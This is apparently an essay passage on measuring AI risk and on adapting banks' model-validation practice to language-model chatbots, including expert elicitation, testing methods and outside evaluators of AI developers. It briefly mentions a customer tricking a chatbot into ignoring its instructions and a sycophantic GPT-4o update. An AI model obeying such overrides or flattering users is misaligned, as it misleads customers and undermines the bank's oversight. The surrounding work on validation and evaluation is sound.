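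A customer's loss from a misstated refund policy is not an injury or damage to property, so general liability insurance probably wouldn't have paid for it anyway. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, is more likely to pay. But in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reported in November that AI exclusions are spreading to those policies too.

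Insurers seem to worry more about many losses at once than about one large loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to aicentral. A fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $5 million in a year, expects $50 million of claims that year, but it would owe $5 billion if a shared model caused every client to have that loss in the same year.

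The exclusions are only moderate evidence that nobody can price these risks. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that the standard exclusion is optional, that many traditional policies still cover AI losses, and that insurers are trying to sell AI cover as a separate product. An insurer that wants to sell AI cover separately has a reason to exclude AI losses from its existing policies even if it can price them. AIG, one of the insurers that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, also told them it had no immediate plans to do so.

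A company may not be able to recover all of a loss from its model's supplier. American Banker notes that suppliers' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A bank that pays $200,000 a year for a model would recover at most $200,000 of a $5 million loss.

### Chains of events and expert estimates

When a disaster has never happened, analysts can try to estimate its probability from the steps that would lead to it. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance that a series of faults damages a reactor's core.

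In the payroll disaster, one request in 1,000 might come from a fraudster, the agent might accept one in 100 of those, and a separate check might miss one in ten of the resulting payments. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of one in a million per request, and the company can measure each rate with a few thousand tests or fewer. But the last two rates have to be conditional on the earlier steps. If the payments that get past the agent also tend to get past the check, a miss rate measured on ordinary mistaken payments will be too low.

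Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a similar method for risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. To use invented numbers, 100 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $100,000 of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year.

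Data on most of these factors are scarce, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, discusses the differences with the others, and then gives a new estimate. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which produces a distribution for the expected damage.

The same team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They approached 43 security experts. Nine took part, and they gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts for all nine scenarios.

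In the ransomware scenario, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times lower. The model and human estimates of how much AI raises the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

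The human estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Across all the scenarios, the models implied that the AI of 2025 raised the risk in seven and lowered it in two. The decreases arose partly because Claude gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

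Two simplifications probably make such estimates too low. The method doesn't model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers. In the invented example, suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and that 50 groups attempt an attack in the first case and 150 in the second. The averages are still 2% and 100, but the expected damage rises from $10 million to $12.5 million. Murray and colleagues also leave out a term that would normally account for routes to success that nobody thought of.

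The distribution that Murray and colleagues produce also describes uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. If every expert were certain that the payroll disaster had a probability of one in a million and cost $5 million, the method would give $5 million with no spread, though actual losses could range from zero to $20 million or more. Calculating an expected shortfall therefore takes further work, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

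A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes closer to describing the extremes. It asked 272 experts how likely each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was over five years under two scenarios. But surveying more experts doesn't necessarily add the knowledge needed. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both AI development and a field such as biological weapons, and that people with both are especially rare.

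### What the EU's code asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the makers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, but not errors such as a misstated refund policy. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

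A company that signs the code commits to describing how each risk could lead to harm, and to estimating the probability and severity of that harm with methods that are at least state of the art. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if it is. It also reports its estimates and reasons to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

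AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the code's parts on modelling and estimating risk a major advance over current practice. That may be true, but the code doesn't require a numerical estimate. It accepts a score such as "moderate", or a table entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as ranges of percentages and euros. The levels at which a company must add safeguards also have to refer to what the model can do, but they don't have to refer to estimated risk. A company could therefore comply without estimating expected harm as the formula defines it.

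### The charge of false precision

Multiplying several guesses produces another guess, but it can look like a measurement. A board that reads "$5.1 million a year" may not realise that $5 million of it comes from one person's guess about a one-in-a-million event. Companies can also manipulate the numbers. If a rule forbids risks above $10 million, a company can usually find a defensible probability that brings its estimate down to $9 million, much as JPMorgan's reported VaR fell below its limit when the bank changed the model.

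When data are missing, one answer is to give ranges instead of exact probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This is more honest, but the bands widen when multiplied. If the top of each band is ten times the bottom, multiplying three of them gives a range whose top is 1,000 times its bottom.

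A wide range of estimates can still be enough to make some decisions. Suppose the expected harm from the payroll disaster is between $500,000 and $50 million a year, and an extra check would prevent half of it. The check is then worth between $250,000 and $25 million. If it costs $100,000, the company should buy it whichever expert is right. If it costs $3 million, the range is too wide to show whether the check is worth buying, and reporting the expected harm as $5 million would hide that uncertainty.

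A company that launches the agent without putting numbers on the risk has still, in effect, judged it to be small enough. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, since two people who both call a risk "significant" may have losses a hundred times apart in mind. Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong, because a forecast that damage will grow tenfold is clearly mistaken if damage stays the same. Checking forecasts against outcomes works well for common losses but poorly for rare ones, since a year could easily pass without the payroll disaster whether its probability is one in a million or one in 10 million.

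The objection is most serious when a number serves as a pass mark. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues cite this limit as an example of what numbers make possible, but Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm such a rate. If a regulator limited the agent's expected harm to $5 million a year, an estimate of $4 million that could be ten times too low wouldn't justify approving it. To allow for that uncertainty, the estimate would have to be below $500,000.

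## Applying banks' validation practice to language models

An estimate of a chatbot's expected harm is more credible if someone other than its author has checked it. Banks call this validation. A validator checks whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and identifies its limits, usually before anyone relies on it.

Banks disagreed about whether to validate language models even before SR 26-2 left these models out of its scope. Of 13 banks that the trade publication Risk.net canvassed, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to its *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided based on the level of risk. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, another Risk.net article, suggests that supervisors could come to expect the validation that several large banks do voluntarily, because SR 11-7 also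 began as industry practice.

A hypothetical bank uses two models. One scores loan applicants by how likely they are to default. The other is a vendor's language model, which powers a customer chatbot that answers questions about fees and accounts from the bank's documents.

### Conceptual soundness

The credit-scoring model might multiply 15 facts about an applicant by 15 weights and add up the results. To check whether the design makes sense, a validator reads the weights, looks at the loans the developers fitted them to, and questions the assumptions. If missed payments improve an applicant's score, she has found an error before anyone defaults. She can also draw conclusions about applicants the model hasn't been tested on. If the weight on income is positive, a higher income can never lower a score, all else being equal.

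A language model has billions of weights, and none has a meaning that a validator could check as she would check a weight in a scorecard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that validators start with the published research on the vendor's model, then review how the bank has customised it, including the prompts, the decoding settings and any data used for further training. Some parts of the bank's chatbot are as easy to read as a scorecard. For example, a validator can read its documents and find an outdated fee page before any customer asks about it.

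Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recommend comparing the model with a simpler alternative. For the chatbot, this could be a search tool that shows customers the relevant paragraph of the fee schedule word for word. The tool may show the wrong paragraph, but it can't misquote the fee schedule. If it helps customers nearly as well as the chatbot does, the bank has little reason to accept the chatbot's extra risk.

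For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as more practical options. But neither lets the validator predict how the chatbot will answer a question she hasn't tried. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that it may be possible to trace each fact in an answer to its source, but that explaining the model's behaviour as a whole may require a new idea of what an explanation is. The validator therefore has to rely much more on tests.

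### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Suppose the scoring model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect about 200 defaults, and usually between 170 and 230 if borrowers default independently. If 320 default, either the model is wrong or something has changed, such as the economy.

A chatbot's answer has no such probability attached. If the chatbot gives the fee for a transfer as $30, the validator can only compare that with the fee schedule. In some ways this is easier than checking a credit score. She knows at once whether the answer is right, whereas a loan takes months or years to go bad. She can also check any answer, but she can't check the scores of applicants the bank rejected, because she never learns whether they would have repaid.

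She no longer sees the outcome, because the bank seldom finds out whether a customer believed a wrong answer and lost money. This comparison therefore measures the failure rate and not the harm. It also needs a correct answer, and there may be none when a customer asks whether to combine their debts into one loan. For chatbots that answer from documents, Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose scoring whether the documents support the answer, whether the answer addresses the question, and whether the search found the right documents. A chatbot can score well on all three and still give poor advice.

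### Ongoing monitoring and the model inventory

A scoring model stays the same until the bank changes it, so the validator mostly checks for changes outside the model, such as different kinds of borrowers or a rise in defaults.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues want a monitoring plan for generative AI to state what the bank measures, how often, which results are unacceptable and how the bank will respond to them. Suppose the bank's reviewers check 500 of the chatbot's responses each month and investigate if they find ten or more failures. If the failure rate stayed at 1%, they would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If it doubled to 2%, they would have only about a 54% chance of noticing in any given month. They would then have to work out whether the customers, the documents or the vendor's model had changed.

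Many banks don't monitor their language models this closely. In a survey covered by WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, only one respondent, a specialist European lender, reviewed a complete record of its models' prompts and outputs. About half the banks kept logs but used them mainly for audits or to investigate problems that had already occurred, which gives no early warning.

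A bank keeps an inventory of its models so that it knows what to monitor. These inventories range from 25–74 models at some banks to 2,500–4,999 at one very large American bank, according to Risk.net's model risk benchmarking page. An entry for the scoring model would include its purpose, owner and limitations. It is less obvious what an entry should cover for language models. WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* describes executives deciding whether applications built on language models should count as models.

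A bank's model inventory works better if it lists each application along with the model version it uses. If it lists only the vendor's model, the bank's customer chatbot and its tool for tidying meeting notes share one entry despite their very different risks. The bank might also not notice that ten applications depend on the same vendor if it lists them without their models. The inventory can't easily cover a general assistant that staff use for whatever they like. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose restricting each tool to an approved task and keeping records of how people use it, though this removes much of the reason for buying a general assistant.

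### Effective challenge and vendor models

SR 26-2 also calls for effective challenge, which is critical review by experts who are competent, independent and able to force changes. The validator of the scoring model might build a rival model from the same data, show that it predicts defaults better, and refuse approval until the developers respond. With the chatbot, she can still refuse approval or insist on different instructions, better documents or a narrower range of questions, but she can't make the vendor retrain its model.

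Using a language model as the judge can weaken the validator's independence, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the chatbot being tested. Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost a third of banks have partly automated their testing of generative AI, but that few let a language model approve a system without a person involved.

A person's approval may also be weak evidence that a model's output is correct. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one bank in five uses tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works. A reviewer who approves every draft might have an excellent model or might not be reading the drafts. The bank could find out by mixing 50 drafts with known errors into her work and counting how many she catches.

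Banks already buy models from vendors, and under SR 26-2 they should validate these models even when the vendor withholds the code, data or method. For a credit score, a bank can do much of this by comparing the scores with its own borrowers' repayments. It can also test a language model through the vendor's interface, but it usually can't see the training data, so it can't rule out that the data included some of the test questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that the same prompt and settings can give different results in the test environment and the live product, and suggest that validators check for this.

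### The argument for transfer

The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud have jointly argued that banks should keep relying on their established frameworks for model risk when they adopt generative AI. Google sells such systems to banks, which gives it a reason to prefer rules that banks already know how to follow, but the Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud may still be right. The case for carrying validation over to language models rests on four premises:

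1. The model has a stated purpose, so the validator knows what to test.
2. Its outputs can be compared with outcomes.
3. The validator can examine the model.
4. The model that she validates is the one in use.

If all four conditions hold, the bank can validate a language model as it would any other model. They hold fairly well for the credit-scoring model, though the bank never sees how rejected applicants would have behaved. They are harder to meet for the bank's chatbot.

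The chatbot's stated purpose is to answer questions about fees and accounts. The scoring model accepts only its 15 facts, but a customer can type anything into the chatbot, including a question about whether to declare bankruptcy. Suppose customers ask a million questions a month, 5% are outside the stated purpose, and a filter stops 90% of those. The chatbot still answers 5,000 questions a month that the validator had no particular reason to test.

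Comparing the model's output with outcomes works for facts in the bank's documents but works poorly for advice. The validator can read everything the bank wrote but cannot inspect the model the vendor trained. She can only observe how it responds to the prompts she can afford to send.

The fourth premise is the easiest to break, because the vendor can break it without telling anyone. If the validator finishes her tests on Monday and the vendor updates the model on Tuesday, her report describes a model that no customer uses. A contract can keep the version unchanged for a while, but vendors retire old versions, and the bank must test the replacement before switching. The bank can also break the premise by editing the system prompt or adding a document.

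The usual reply is that the bank should validate the application, not the general model. The application has a narrower purpose, such as a chatbot that must quote the right fee, and the vendor's model's unrelated abilities don't matter to the bank. The bank can check the application's answers against its own documents. It also controls the prompt, the documents and the filters, so it can keep them fixed after validation.

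This reply seems right but incomplete, and it makes validating the chatbot worthwhile. It largely restores the premises about purpose and outcomes, and a fixed model version restores the fourth premise for as long as the contract lasts. But the chatbot still runs on a general model. A customer who tricks it into ignoring its instructions can use abilities unrelated to fees, and tests of fee questions give little evidence about those abilities. Validating ten applications one at a time also gives little evidence about the chance that one bad update harms all ten. Risk.net's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes some banks as leaving AI to specialist model teams and others as treating it as a risk for senior leadership. A model team may notice dependence on a single vendor, for example, but be unable to fix it.

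### Three proposals

Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out the most complete plan for adapting SR 11-7's practices. Before testing, the bank rates the application by how much the business relies on it, the consequences of errors, its complexity and how feasible the necessary controls are. The rating sets the minimum amount of work. Validators then carry out six reviews of conceptual soundness and five of outcomes, and check that the bank has controls such as limits on who can use the tool.

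Bhattacharyya and colleagues list three automated methods for detecting hallucination. One uses a separate model to check whether the source documents contradict the answer. Another generates several answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a warning. The third has a language model write questions about the facts in an answer, answer them independently, and compare the results. All three could miss an error that comes from an outdated fee page. The answer agrees with its source, the chatbot gives it every time, and a model that answers the verification questions from the same page will confirm it. They also advise having people check a sample, which would catch the error if the reviewers used the current fee schedule.

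The plan is a sensible checklist, but the paper contains no experiment or data. It doesn't show that following the plan helps a bank find more faults.

Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, go into more detail on applications that answer from a fixed collection of documents. Their procedure has roughly these steps:

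1. Convert the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and group them by topic.
2. Sample documents from every topic and have a language model write questions about them.
3. Score the chatbot's answers automatically, for instance by how closely each sentence resembles the nearest sentence in the sources.
4. Use human labels to convert these scores into probabilities that a person would approve of the answer.
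5. Use a second set of human labels to decide which answers are too uncertain for the automated score.

Sampling from every topic prevents a few large topics from dominating the test. But the sample covers what is in the documents, which may differ from what customers ask about. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore add tests with misspellings, misleading information and questions the documents don't answer.

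The similarity score in the third step is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the four sentences of an answer score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.40, the average is about 0.81, and the sentence with the lowest score is the most likely to be invented. However, a sentence with the wrong fee may still score high, because "A transfer costs $30" and "A transfer costs $3" are nearly identical. Sudjianto and colleagues also use models that classify whether a source supports a statement, which should detect such errors better.

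The last step uses conformal prediction. For each response in the second human-labelled set, the tester computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the fourth step gave to the label the person chose. She then finds a cut-off q that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new response, she keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.4, a label needs a probability of at least 60%. A response with a 95% probability of being labelled "good" gets only that label. One with a 55% probability gets neither "good" nor "bad", so it goes to a person.

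If the new responses come from the same mix as the labelled ones, the labels kept will include the human label about 90% of the time. This guarantee is weak for rare failures, because a system that labels every answer "good" can satisfy it while missing every failure. A bank would need a separate check on bad answers, and it may have few examples of them to learn from.

Sudjianto and colleagues prefer these scores to a language model acting as judge, because they consider such a judge opaque and prone to the same misconceptions as the model it assesses. The preference is reasonable, though the embeddings also come from neural networks, and a language model still writes the questions. The paper illustrates the method with plots of weak topics and of the calibration, but doesn't describe the data behind the plots or give the number of human labels. It therefore shows how to do the calculations,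 but not how many of a real chatbot's errors they would find.

The newest of the three proposals does include experiments. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, send the same prompt to a model many times, group responses that mean the same thing, and record how often each meaning occurs. They then change the prompt and measure how far the distribution has moved. One of their measures is the total variation distance

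½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of response i before and after the change. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no response in common.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to classify the risk of an invented borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The rules in the prompt defined debt payments of 30–50% of income as medium risk, so the correct answer for this borrower, at 40%, was "medium". They tried five wordings at three temperatures, with 100 runs each. The model sometimes answered "high", and how often it did so depended strongly on the wording. Asking it to review the figures didn't reliably help and sometimes made its answers worse.

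With one wording, some responses began with "high risk" and then corrected themselves. The model was right every time if the whole response counts, but these responses are failures if only the first classification does. A loan officer who reads to the end would get the correct answer, while software that reads only the first line would not, so the bank has to choose the rule that matches how it uses the response. A validator might also ask why the bank wants a language model for this task, since a few lines of ordinary code would apply the rules correctly every time.

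The other experiment asked the model to name the best music album ever, 50 times at each temperature. At the highest temperature, *The Dark Side of the Moon* was the answer in 82% of runs. When an earlier message said that the user disliked the album, its share fell to 4%. Treating the album as an undesirable output and the message as a control, Garcia-Lorite and Merino's measure of effectiveness is

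1 − (share with the control / share without it) = 1 − 4/82 ≈ 95%

The 4% is two runs out of 50, so the true share could be from about 0.5% to 14%. When the dislike and the question were in a single message, the album never appeared in 300 runs. The position of an instruction can therefore matter as much as its content, which is useful for a bank deciding where to put a rule about quoting fees.

A bank could use the same method to monitor a vendor's model without seeing inside it, by repeating a fixed set of prompts every week and measuring how much the answers had changed. But the total variation distance is poor at detecting rare failures. If the share of wrong fees rises from 0.01% to 1%, the distance is only about 0.01, and a harmless change in how the chatbot greets people could produce a much larger one. Some of the smaller shifts in the album experiment may also be chance. Garcia-Lorite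 and Merino count a change of more than six percentage points as real for descriptive purposes, but with 50 runs per sample, two samples from the same distribution can easily differ by that much.

They present the results as illustrations from one model, not as general facts about language models. None of the three papers tests a deployed chatbot or checks whether applications that pass go on to fail less often. The proposals are also not fully independent. Tarun Joshi of Wells Fargo is an author of two of them, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino thank Agus Sudjianto for comments on the third. A more convincing test would be to plant known errors in several chatbots and count how many each method finds.

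### Whether developers' own reviews are effective challenge

Because the bank can't examine the general model, it depends on the work of the developer and the developer's reviewers. System cards are the closest equivalent to the documents a bank's model developers give a validator. They are useful evidence, but the company selling the model chose the tests and wrote the report. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing in late 2026 still happened inside the companies.

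Outsiders also test models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI reported that August. In September 2026, both companies pledged to let outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work inside them. Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The first of these evaluators is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

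These reviewers are probably as competent as anyone could be. Developers know their models best, and outside specialists can bring knowledge of fields such as biology. Their methods are weaker. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. According to Kumari, Anthropic itself warned in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves over a longer conversation. A bank's validator has an easier job because she can compare a fee with the fee schedule.

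The evaluators' independence is more doubtful. The companies choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays for Faculty's work. Payment alone shouldn't disqualify an evaluator, since banks pay their own validators, and SR 26-2 gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewer's place in the organisation. A stronger objection is that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would avoid the payment problem.

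Reviewers also need to be able to report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets from rivals, but how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves.

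Access comparable to an employee's is less useful to evaluators if employees won't answer their questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

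The largest gap is in the power to force changes. A bank's validator can delay a launch if the bank's rules allow it. The reported terms for embedded evaluators cover access, funding and publication, but not a right to delay or stop a release. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic covered models that were already public. Even inside a company, experts without authority may change little. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

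Validators in banks make mistakes too, and JPMorgan's own model review group approved the faulty VaR model in the London Whale case. But banks also have supervisors who can act against unsafe practices. AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary, and NPR reports that it signalled no government regulation for now. An evaluator's main power is therefore to publish its findings, so the dispute over editorial control matters more than it would in a bank. If a published report describes a serious fault, a bank that uses the model can refuse the next version or switch to another vendor.
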